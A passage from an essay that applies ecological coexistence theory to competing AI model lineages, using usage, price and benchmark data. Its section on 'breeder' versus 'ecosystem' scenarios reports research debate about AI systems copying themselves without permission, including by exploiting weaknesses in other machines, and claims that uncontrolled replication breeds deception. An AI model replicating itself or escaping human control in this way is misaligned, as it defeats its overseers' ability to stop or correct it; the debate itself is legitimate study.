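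The theory also assumes stationary conditions, which may fluctuate, but only around a constant average. Terry (2025), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, tested what happens when conditions break this assumption. He kept a highland fruit fly, which prefers cooler conditions, in 240 small vials and raised the temperature by 0.4°C each generation, starting at 24°C. He introduced a lowland species that tolerates heat better into half of the vials. In half of all the vials, the temperature also varied randomly around the rising trend.

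When the temperature rose steadily and a competitor was present, the highland fly died out after 6.1 generations on average. The theory had predicted 8.0, with a central range of 6.3 to 9.4. The average extinction happened at about the temperature where the theory most strongly supported coexistence. The prediction was closer under variable warming, with 6.6 generations predicted and 5.8 observed.

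Terry also simulated the populations without coexistence theory. This gave a more accurate date under steady warming, 6.3 generations, but missed most of the effect of competition. Without the competitor, the simulation predicted almost the same date, 6.3 generations, but the flies lasted 7.6.

The theory therefore correctly showed that competition was a threat, but the date it predicted for the loss was imprecise and too late. Terry considers this close to a best case, because he studied two species in a controlled environment with far more replicates than most field studies have. He also fitted the model largely to data from the same experiment, although the predictions were similar when he left out the vials used for the main test.

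### How long coexistence lasts in small populations

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a population can shrink to a thousandth of a plant and still recover. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and bad luck can wipe out a small one even when it is expected to grow. Every species eventually dies out, so the practical question is how long coexistence lasts.

Schreiber, Levine and colleagues, in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world?*, estimated how long species would coexist in 90 pairings of 18 annual plants from California. They used measurements by Godoy and others, who had sown individual plants among different densities of competitors and counted the seeds each produced. The standard theory, which ignores chance, predicted that the two species would coexist in 8 pairings and that one would exclude the other in 82. Schreiber and colleagues then simulated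 the pairings for 10 million years, giving each plant a random number of offspring. They calculated how much longer, on average, two species would coexist after they had already lived together for a long time.

For most of the 82 pairings, the expected time of coexistence was less than five years, and a larger habitat made little difference. For the other 8, the expected time grew exponentially with the size of the community. Even with 10 individuals of the rarer species, these pairings were predicted to last more than 1,000 years. The theory's distinction between coexistence and exclusion therefore still matters in quite small populations.

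Invasion growth rates predicted exactly how long coexistence would last less reliably. The researchers could estimate this for seven of the eight pairings in a very small simulated habitat, because the eighth never lost a species. The lower of the two invasion growth rates explained 60 per cent of the variation in coexistence times, and the long-run size of the smaller population explained 34 per cent. A model that used both growth rates and both population sizes explained more than 99 per cent.

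In two of the seven pairings, strengthening the stronger competitor sometimes made coexistence last longer. This competitor was the less numerous of the two, so the extra advantage made it less likely to die out by chance.

All these times come from simulations. Checking them against real plants would take hundreds or thousands of generations.

Chance can also keep very similar species together for a while. Song and colleagues note that an advantage smaller than 1 divided by the effective size of the community has almost no visible effect. In a community of 1,000, two species' shares would drift at random if one's advantage over the other were less than a tenth of a per cent.

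### What 84 empirical studies found

For their 2026 review, Adler and colleagues screened 1,230 search results and found 84 studies that applied the theory to a particular community, in the field or in the laboratory. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, and 24 estimated how much particular mechanisms contributed to growth from rarity. (A few did both.) Forty-one of the 84 studies were on grasslands or similar plants, and 33 of those were on annual plants.

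The reviewers could compare results across studies for three kinds of mechanism. If a mechanism had no real effect, estimation errors would make it appear to help a rare species about half the time.

| Mechanism | Estimates in which it helped the rare species | 95 per cent confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage effect over time | 69% | 49–84% | 8 |
| Relative nonlinearity of competition | 49% | 33–65% | 4 |
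| All mechanisms that do not need fluctuations | 79% | 62–90% | 12 |

The reviewers conclude that there is solid evidence for the storage effect and for mechanisms that do not depend on fluctuations. The evidence for the storage effect is weaker than they conclude, because its confidence interval just includes 50 per cent. The other mechanisms have better support, but this category includes separate resources as well as specialized predators. Only two studies isolated the effect of natural enemies, and none used the theory to isolate trade-offs in resource use. Those trade-offs are the closest ecological parallel if AI lineages coexist by depending on different customers or inputs.

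Of the 64 studies that fitted a model, 49 reported no validation, 9 compared the model with the data used to fit it, and only 6 used independent data. The reviewers, who include their own papers in this criticism, write that they do not know how much faith to put in the numerical results. In one of the encouraging cases, Hart and others (2019) predicted long-run abundances from short competition experiments, and the predictions agreed well with what happened when they followed the populations over time.

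### Communities that have already survived

Ecologists mostly study established communities, which don't include species that arrived long ago and failed to persist. Studying these communities can therefore make coexistence look easier than it is for new arrivals.

Chu and Adler (2015), whose work Barabás and colleagues review, followed individual plants for 13 to 40 years in five grasslands in western North America. The average niche overlap was 0.29 and the average fitness ratio was 1.5, so the plants were well within the limits for coexistence. Chu and Adler thought this was partly because they had studied only the most dominant species, which had done best.

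The same bias affects the argument that several powerful AI systems would settle into a lasting balance because species and companies have done so. The comparison leaves out the species and companies that failed to find a niche.

Experiments that put new combinations of competitors together avoid much of this bias, and their results vary widely. In the California data, only 8 of the 90 pairings were predicted to coexist, but Godoy and others measured competition at a single place and time, so they would have missed any fluctuations that help species coexist. In the yeast study, the researchers added other bacteria to a culture of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. The original pair coexisted with 5 of 11 newcomers over a week, but after evolving for 4,000 generations, the pair excluded 11 of 12. By contrast, when researchers fed worms 20 different trios of non-native bacteria, full exclusion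 occurred in only 3, although one species was much more abundant than the others in most of the trios.

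## What grows, what is scarce and what extinction means for an AI lineage

The coexistence condition compares growth rates, so anyone who applies it to AI lineages must first decide what is growing. Ecologists can usually count plants or flies. For an AI lineage, the candidates are running copies, the computing power used to run them, tokens served (the word fragments that language models read and write), revenue, and share of total use. These measures can move in opposite directions, and ecology has no ready rule for choosing among them.

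### Measures of abundance

Running copies look most like individual organisms, but people can start and stop thousands of them at will. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. A daily count of copies would probably have shown a boom and then a crash, neither related to competition from other lineages.

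Measuring a lineage by the computing power used for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one, puts large and small models on one scale and counts use inside the developer's own company. But a lineage appears to shrink on this measure when engineers serve the same customers with less hardware.

Tokens are easier to observe, but they vary a lot in value. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) analyses 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models through one interface, between January 2024 and April 2026. The share of tokens from requests in which a model called an external tool rose from almost zero to about half. Their share of spending rose more slowly because the price of such tokens fell. On another platform, Vercel, open-weight models served 29 per cent of tokens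 in June 2026 but received less than 4 per cent of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic's models served 32 per cent of tokens and received 61 per cent of spending, so their tokens brought in, on average, at least 13 times as much as open-weight tokens.

A constant difference in price would not affect the coexistence condition. If we count lineage 1 in dollars instead of tokens, α₁₁ and α₂₁ change by the same factor, because both measure the effect of one unit of lineage 1. The ratio α₂₁/α₁₁ stays the same, and so does α₁₂/α₂₂. The niche overlap and the fitness ratio depend only on these two ratios, so we could count one lineage in tokens and the other in dollars.

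The choice does matter when prices change. Revenue is the number of tokens multiplied by the price, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If the price falls faster than the number of tokens rises, revenue shrinks. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a case that came fairly close to this. OpenAI's token volume on Vercel nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent, so the average token was worth roughly 40 per cent less. If the drop had been 60 per cent, revenue would have fallen even though use nearly doubled.

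In an invented example, the choice of measure changes whether a newcomer appears to be growing or shrinking. The newcomer serves 1 trillion tokens in a year at $2 per million and earns $2 million. The next year it serves 1.5 trillion at $1 per million and earns $1.5 million. It is recovering from rarity if we measure tokens, but heading for extinction if we measure revenue. We cannot tell which is right without knowing its costs. If the cost of serving a million tokens fell from $1.50 to $0.50, the newcomer's surplus grew from $500,000 to $750,000, and it can pay for further growth. If the cost fell only to $1.20, the surplus turned into a loss of $300,000.

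Even reported revenue is not always comparable between developers, because they seem to differ in whether they count sales through cloud companies' marketplaces before or after the cloud company's fee. In 2025, according to Peterson, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through these marketplaces, whose fees took about 16 per cent of those sales.

A lineage's share of use can fall while its use rises. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. A lineage whose share dropped from 20 to 2 per cent over those months would still have ended up serving nearly seven times as many tokens a week. Share is still a useful check, because the ecological test assumes that the resident has stopped growing, whereas in an expanding market residents grow too. A rare lineage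 that grows more slowly than its established rivals may owe all its growth to the expansion, and may start to shrink when the expansion ends.

All these figures cover a small part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of tokens worldwide. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, add that a complete measure of open models is nearly impossible, because people can run them on their own machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses downloads instead, with detailed data on 851,000 models. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used, since one download may supply a large company and another may never be run.

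### Limiting factors

The main candidates for limiting factors in AI are partly common to all lineages and partly separate.

| Limiting factor | What lineages share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers and cloud companies | Long contracts, in-house chip designs, export controls |
| Energy | The grid, if their data centres are in the same region | Location, private power plants |
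| Customer spending | Customers who can switch between models | Different tasks, languages and legal requirements |
| Investment | Investors who can choose among developers | Investors with ties to one developer, national subsidies |
| Data | Public text, which training does not use up | Private records, conversations with a lineage's own users |

Chips are mostly a common pool, but contracts divide it up for years. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations over about a decade. Roughly 80 per cent of these either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Such contracts keep capacity from rivals, much as an animal's territory does, but the developer must keep paying even if its customers leave. The cloud companies that supply the capacity may also serve rival models or develop their own.

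Customer spending is harder to classify. In the OpenRouter data, the average account uses more than five models, and 70 per cent of accounts use at least two providers, so rival lineages share customers there. They compete less for the same spending if a customer sends difficult work to one model and routine work to another, a pattern that *State of AI* (2026) reports for closed and open models.

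Total spending can also grow. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would together need annual revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion after ten years to justify the valuations of their 2026 funding rounds, depending on assumptions about profit margins and investors' required returns. The higher figure would exceed worldwide customer spending on AI software and services if that spending were then $2 trillion a year, and would be 28 per cent of it at $10 trillion.

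Investors can support a lineage before customers do. In 2025, Anthropic had operating losses of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but it still expanded. The Lotka–Volterra equations assume that growth depends on how abundant the competitors are now, but investment depends on what people expect later. Investment can therefore make it hard to tell, for years, whether a lineage could sustain itself even without rivals. Most investors can choose among developers, but some are cloud companies that also sell computing power to the developer they fund, which gives them a second reason to support it.

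Public text does not fit the definition of a limiting factor well. Two developers can train on the same web pages without leaving less for each other, so a shortage of text may slow both of them without making them competitors. They do compete for an exclusive licence to a publisher's archive, because only one of them can hold it.

These five factors are not independent. Customer spending attracts investment, and both pay for chips and energy. Levin's limit on the number of coexisting species is set by the number of factors that can vary separately, so lineages that compete for the same customers may in effect be competing for a single factor. Two lineages would probably have more room to coexist if they served customers with different needs than if they bought chips from different suppliers.

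### Breeders and ecosystems

People now choose which AI models to train, buy and retire. In a different setting, AI systems would copy themselves and compete for machines without anyone's approval. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that self-replication in an ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

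The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered them in *PNAS* in July 2026 with a commentary called "Domesticated, not feral". He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks current AI is further from it than they suggest. In a longer version of the commentary, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares two examples from their paper, Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and counts only Tierra as an ecosystem. Tierra is a digital world that runs in isolation, where small programs replicate on their own and compete for memory and processing time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, but their chance of producing offspring depends largely on coding tests that people chose.

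The two sides disagree most about open weights. Müller and colleagues point out that copying and modifying an open model is cheap, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. They think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that dog breeds and medieval crops came from the separate decisions of thousands of people. He adds that such varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on a single type. If he is right, decentralised breeding would also favour coexistence, because breeders who want different things give lineages separate sources of growth.

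They also disagree about whether breeders can stay in control. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers selected animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which did not make the animals harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which now far surpass human players and are no harder to control than before. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues say that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that selecting on behaviour carries risks, but notes that animal breeders did the same for millennia without knowing genetics.

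The copying experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves without permission, but not that a population of them could sustain itself. To do so, each copy would have to make more than one new copy, on average, before someone shut it down. The market for AI today is therefore a breeder scenario, in which people control which systems are copied, although the coexistence condition could also apply to systems that reproduce on their own.

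In a breeder scenario, a lineage's per-capita growth rate depends on the decisions of customers, developers and investors. A competition coefficient measures how much each unit of a rival's use shifts those decisions against the lineage. The coefficients are meaningful only while people keep making choices in roughly the same way, and a developer can end a thriving lineage for legal or strategic reasons unrelated to competition. People can also protect a rare lineage on purpose. For example, a large company's policy of always keeping a second supplier, whichever one that is, is a stabilizing mechanism.

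In an ecosystem scenario, the per-capita growth rate is new copies minus shutdowns, per existing copy. Lineages would compete for machines and electricity, and customer spending would matter only to systems that earned money to pay for their hardware. Security teams would act as predators. If they concentrated on whichever lineage was most common, rare ones would gain an advantage, just as specialized predators can help rare species.

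The condition does not require mutation in either scenario. Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation includes a case with two lineages whose behaviour never changes. Each copy takes one of two actions, and only the copies that chose the right one for that generation reproduce. Suppose the first action is right in 70 per cent of generations. A lineage in which 70 per cent of copies choose it outgrows one in which half do by about 8.6 per cent per generation in the long run, so the ratio of their sizes doubles about every eight generations. Neither lineage has a limit of its own in this model, so the slower one's share falls towards zero, as with Hardin's two depositors. Mutation would change the growth rates and coefficients over time, so any prediction would hold only for a limited period.

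Darwinian evolution, by contrast, requires heritable variation. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators check AI deployments for five properties: self-replication, changes that persist in later copies, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to outside systems such as cloud computing. A group of identical self-copying agents would lack variation, so it could not evolve, but it could still drive out a rival.

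### When a lineage is extinct

In the coexistence test, a lineage is extinct if nobody uses it and its use would not grow if someone restarted it. This definition is adapted from the ecological one and fits some AI lineages poorly.

A lineage includes its successive versions, so it does not go extinct when one version replaces another. Usage data can obscure this. Borri and colleagues treat each version as a separate model, with separate records for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A reader who mistook each record for a species would see extinctions every few months.

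A company that stops training its own models and sells an adapted version of a rival's open model is harder to classify. Its lineage continues if we define lineages by developer, but has merged into the rival's if we define them by descent. It makes more sense to follow the company when studying competition over customers, and the weights when studying the risk of shared failures. Lo and Zhao stress in their paper on humans and AI that a single fault can disable many systems at once if they share weights and infrastructure.

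Stored weights resemble seeds in the soil, except that seeds gradually die and people can copy a file indefinitely. But a stored model stays the same while its rivals improve, so its chances of growing after a restart usually fall. Storage therefore protects a lineage mainly against accidents, such as a technical failure or a brief bankruptcy, after which someone can restart the model. In Lo and Zhao's model, restarting depends on people, who may prefer to restore the systems that have benefited them.

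Restarting a lineage may also require a minimum size, which would be a strong Allee effect. A developer needs engineers, hardware and enough customers to cover its fixed costs, so a lineage that could have continued at its old size may be unable to return from zero.

Open weights are especially hard to destroy because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. They can also affect the market even when almost nobody uses them. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), businesses choose between a paid model and a free open one by comparing the profit they would make with each. Suppose a business would make $100,000 a year with the paid model, before paying the seller's fee, and $70,000 with the free one. The seller can charge at most $30,000. If it charges $29,000, the business picks the paid model. Without the free model, the seller could have charged nearly $100,000, so the free model cuts its revenue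 from this business by up to $71,000 a year without having any users. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also treats open weights as an outside option that a business can fall back on when it bargains with a provider.

An open model can restrain a paid rival's prices even when nobody uses it. The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out this effect, because the term for the open model's influence, α₁₂N₂, is zero when nobody uses the model (N₂ = 0). To include the effect, one would have to treat the unused model as part of the paid lineage's environment, where it would lower that lineage's intrinsic growth rate. Because an open model can restrain prices without being able to recover from rarity, its influence on prices is not evidence that its lineage will persist.

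In practice, the restraint is weaker than in the example. Nagle and Yue found that many customers on OpenRouter kept using closed models when open ones were cheaper and better on standard tests. Switching would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to use open models, so the reluctance is probably greater elsewhere. The restraint also weakens if the paid model improves and the open one does not. Peterson warns that open releases may not continue.

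Open models can also reduce a rival's profit without reducing its use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the use of both open and closed models grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in 2025, but that companies that depend heavily on selling access to models may see their margins shrink.

A strong model that its developer keeps for internal use has no customers, revenue or market share, but its lineage is not extinct. The model may use a lot of computing power and help build its own successors. Anthropic, for example, reports that its models write a substantial part of its code. A developer could also stop selling access and earn its income from what its models discover. Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has its own pipeline of drug candidates, which could bring in money without selling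 access to a model. A lineage funded this way would compete with others for chips and electricity but hardly at all for customers' spending on AI, and its size could be measured only by the computing power it used.

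## Capability gaps and fitness differences

A capability gap is a difference in measured ability, such as two models' scores on the same test. The fitness ratio compares how well two lineages can grow under the factors that limit them both. Greater ability raises a lineage's fitness if it attracts customers or lets the developer charge more. But price, running cost, speed, access and trust also affect growth, so the lineage with the more capable models can have the lower fitness.

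### What benchmark scores leave out

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third on an index of ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares it with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that scored higher. Kimi K3 produced tokens less than half as fast as Fable 5. Its price per token was 30 per cent of Fable 5's, but it needed unusually many tokens to reach an answer, so running the full set of tests cost 43 per cent as much. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's serving capacity, and the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Because computing power was limiting its growth, a higher test score would not have brought in more subscribers.

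Banks, hospitals and public bodies often need documented data handling and a company they can hold liable before they can use a model, and a downloaded file of weights provides neither. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey of about 1,400 developers, 17 per cent named inadequate performance as a challenge in using open models, compared with 27 per cent for infrastructure costs and 26 per cent for security, privacy or compliance.

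Chesson's formula for κ (harvest minus maintenance, divided by sensitivity to changes in resources) could combine these influences. For an AI lineage, the harvest could be the revenue from each unit of use when customers are plentiful, and the maintenance could be the cost of serving that use. Ability, speed and trust would raise the revenue, and efficient hardware would lower the cost. Nobody appears to have estimated κ for a real lineage in this way.

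### What a 150-point lead is worth

LM Arena is a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. It turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 150 points gives 0.70, so the higher-rated model should win about 70 per cent of comparisons.

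Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) point out in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that only the differences between LM Arena ratings have meaning. Dividing one rating by another therefore does not give a fitness ratio. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,350 have a ratio of 1.11, but if LM Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ratio would fall to 1.06 while every expected win rate stayed the same.

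A win rate between two models does not give their fitness ratio, because its effect on growth depends on how buyers choose. Suppose the higher-rated model wins 70 per cent of comparisons. A buyer who compares the two once and keeps the winner will choose it 70 per cent of the time, while a buyer who runs 25 comparisons and keeps the more frequent winner will choose it about 98 per cent of the time. If both models are good enough for the job, a buyer may take the cheaper one regardless of the win rate.

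The 98 per cent figure holds only if the lower-rated model's wins are random. If 30 per cent of buyers consistently prefer that model because it suits their tasks, further testing will not change their minds, and the rating would not show this niche difference.

An invented example shows how much the fitness ratio can vary. A lower-rated model sells for $4 per million tokens and costs $2 to run, leaving a surplus of $2. A model rated 150 points higher costs $3 to run. If both lineages' growth is equally sensitive to changes in customer spending, the fitness ratio is the higher-rated model's surplus divided by the lower-rated model's $2.

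| Extra that buyers will pay for the higher-rated model | Its price | Its surplus | Fitness ratio | Both persist if overlap is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 | $1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 25% | $5 | $2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | $8 | $5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 300% | $16 | $13 | 6.5 | 0.15 |

The higher-rated model wins 70 per cent of comparisons in every row. But in the first row it is at risk of exclusion, because it costs more to run and buyers will not pay extra for it. In the last row, the lower-rated model can survive only if the two lineages depend on almost entirely different customers.

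### Cheap models and reluctant buyers

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how buyers weigh ability against price, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. For 152 models, they estimated how price varied with Artificial Analysis index score and other features, such as how much text a model can take in at once. Open models cost 87 per cent less than closed models with the same score. In a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90 per cent.

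If buyers had cared only about price and the index score, open models should have taken nearly all the use. In their introduction, Demirer and colleagues say the open models' share of OpenRouter tokens was consistently below 30 per cent. But their detailed results show the share rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then falling to 25 per cent by December as closed models from the American developer xAI became popular. Even in August, most use went to closed models, which cost far more for the same score.

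Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss important differences in ability, or that users may discount open models because of their brands, privacy concerns or weaker customer support. Under either explanation, equal scores do not imply equal value to customers. Demirer and colleagues also warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on the index may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61.

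Open models' low share of tokens does not show that closed lineages were fitter overall, because it measures neither growth rate when rare nor revenue. At a discount of 87 per cent, an open model would have to serve nearly eight times as many tokens as a closed one to earn the same revenue. Much of that revenue may not reach the developer, because anyone with enough hardware can host an open model, and more than 20 companies host some of them. Copies of an open model could therefore multiply while its developer struggled to pay for a successor.

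Demirer and colleagues also found that much of the usage went to models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on the index, but models scoring about 0.44 or lower accounted for half of all tokens, and those scoring about 0.6 or lower accounted for 90 per cent. For many purposes, extra ability was apparently not worth its price.

Developers with weaker models could still lose business to the leading lineages, because leading developers also sell smaller, cheaper models below the frontier. Customers' standards were rising too. The median score of the tokens they used had been 0.30 in January 2025, and over the year they got better models for roughly the same average price per token. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore have fallen behind what customers wanted.

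Buyers became less reluctant to use open models in 2026. Open-weight models served 29 per cent of tokens on Vercel in June, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they served 56 per cent in August. On OpenRouter, the share of tokens served by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 per cent in January to 23 per cent in July, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, although the number of tokens they served nearly tripled. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models, many of them open, served 111 of the 210 trillion tokens in one week of November.

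Open models already had a large price advantage in 2025, so price alone does not explain the change. They may have become good enough for more tasks, or buyers may have needed time to switch. Either way, a fitness ratio estimated from the 2025 shares would have been out of date within a year.

The change may also be smaller outside these platforms, whose customers can switch models easily. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that in June 2026 only 5.8 per cent of American businesses that paid for AI used services offering many models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

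### How the gaps have changed

Model ratings on LM Arena have moved closer together. Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organisations and averaged each model's ratings over eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, the gap to the 20th by 61 per cent and the gap to the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not narrow only because a few developers released many versions.

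These figures could overstate how much abilities have converged. If more models enter a ranking, the 10th-best tends to be closer to the leader even if the spread of ability stays the same. People may also find it harder to tell two good answers apart, so model ratings could converge even if the models still differ greatly on difficult work.

Raman and colleagues also matched the ratings to OpenRouter data covering 71 per cent of the platform's tokens. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70 per cent of the matched tokens. This can be consistent with the finding that much use is well below the frontier, because 150 points is a wide band. A model at its lower edge would lose 70 per cent of its comparisons with the leader. The two results are also based on different measures of ability and mostly different periods.

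Fitness differences can grow even when rating gaps shrink. A 53 per cent reduction would shrink a 150-point gap to about 70 points and lower the leader's win rate from 70 to 60 per cent. But if buyers also made 25 comparisons instead of one, they would choose the leader about 85 per cent of the time, more often than before the gap narrowed. Services that make it easier to test and switch models could therefore increase the advantage of a slightly better model.

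The gap between open and closed models is often measured in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It added in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

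*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. As of December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days before that date. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

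The lag is longer for some abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) found that the best open model matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. In August, Semafor reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months.

The leading closed developers were closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October, with Google's best model and another recent Anthropic model tied just below them.

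None of these lags is a fitness difference, because customers differ in how much they would pay to avoid one. A customer who needs the newest model may pay a great deal to avoid waiting three months, while one who translates routine documents may pay nothing.

### What narrows fitness differences and what widens them

Distillation lets a trailing developer imitate a leader's model without repeating all of the research behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of extracting about 16 million exchanges from its models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusations remain contested. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also gives a reason why imitation may work poorly on long tasks. If an imitator has a small chance, ε, of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance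 of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a model trained to imitate another has an independent 1 per cent chance of departing from the other's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 per cent in a task of 10 steps and 63 per cent in one of 100. After a departure, the imitator may face situations missing from its training examples, so one mistake can lead to others. Distillation may therefore close capability gaps faster on short tests than on long tasks.

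Published methods have a similar equalizing effect. Some developers release technical reports or training recipes along with their weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how rivals identify and reproduce a leader's main advances even without such help. The speed of this copying matters as much as whether it happens, but speed is a separate question from how much the advances are worth to customers.

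Shared suppliers can equalize costs and access. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies that ran models for customers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. A small developer can reach customers through these companies without building its own data centres.

Price cuts are harder to classify. If a weaker lineage becomes cheaper to run and passes on the savings, it can attract more customers and keep its surplus. If its costs haven't fallen, a price cut may only shrink the surplus. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model and found that a 1 per cent lower price was associated with about 1.1 per cent more use. At that rate, halving the price would increase token use to about 2.2 times its original level but raise revenue by only 8 per cent. The host's surplus would fall unless its cost per token was less than about 7 per cent of the original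 price. A leader can also cut its prices, which would put more pressure on weaker rivals.

These processes are equalizing at best, because none of them depends on a lineage being rare. Distillation, for example, helps developers whose models are less capable, but those models can be the most widely used. In November, DeepSeek had the two most-used models on OpenRouter for the fifth week in a row, according to Yicai Global, although the best open models still trailed the best closed ones.

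Some equalizing processes may also increase niche overlap. Two lineages with an overlap of 0.6 and a fitness ratio of 1.5 can coexist. If the weaker one copies the stronger so closely that the fitness ratio falls to 1.2 but the overlap rises to 0.9, the highest ratio that allows coexistence is 1.11, and the weaker lineage dies out. Distillation could have this effect if the copy competed for the same customers as the original. So could dependence on the same suppliers if chips became the main limit on both lineages.

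Scarce compute usually widens fitness differences. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Developers with more money or long-term contracts can secure that capacity, while others may have to turn customers away, as Moonshot did. But if the leader runs out of capacity first, some of its customers may go to a rival.

Developers can keep advances from spreading by withholding their training methods. They can also hide or summarize their models' intermediate reasoning, because that reasoning would be especially useful for distillation, and slow down accounts that appear to be collecting training data. These measures protect a lead in ability, but the lead becomes a fitness advantage only if it brings in customers or reduces costs.

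### Unreleased models

The published gaps cover only models that outsiders can test, which is their main limitation. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leading developer's best internal model were four months ahead of its public one, and the open developers had no better unreleased models, the actual lag would be about seven months rather than Raschka's 93 days. Open developers may also have better unreleased models, so the public figures understate the gap only if the leaders' internal models are further ahead of their public ones than the open developers' are.

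An unreleased model can affect competition for customers only indirectly, but a developer could hold back a stronger model until a rival catches up. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators speculate that American developers keep trained models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a rival's growth in today's market could overstate its ability to recover from rarity, because the rival has not yet competed with the leader's best model.

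## Niche differences between AI lineages, and advantages that grow with size

AI lineages differ in skills, price, style, ownership and location. These differences are stabilizing only if each lineage, when it is the resident, harms itself more than it harms the invader (Yamamichi, Gibbs and Levine, 2022, *Integrating eco-evolutionary dynamics and modern coexistence theory*). In parts of the AI industry, size itself may instead be an advantage, making it hard for a rare lineage to grow.

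### What counts as a niche difference

One way to apply the test is to imagine that the leading lineage has grown as far as it can and ask what resource it ran out of. If a small rival can grow without that resource, the difference between them is stabilizing. A difference in speed would usually fail this test. If every customer prefers the faster model, speed is an advantage at any size, so it belongs in the fitness ratio.

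Six differences that people might expect to protect AI lineages can each pass or fail, depending on the circumstances.

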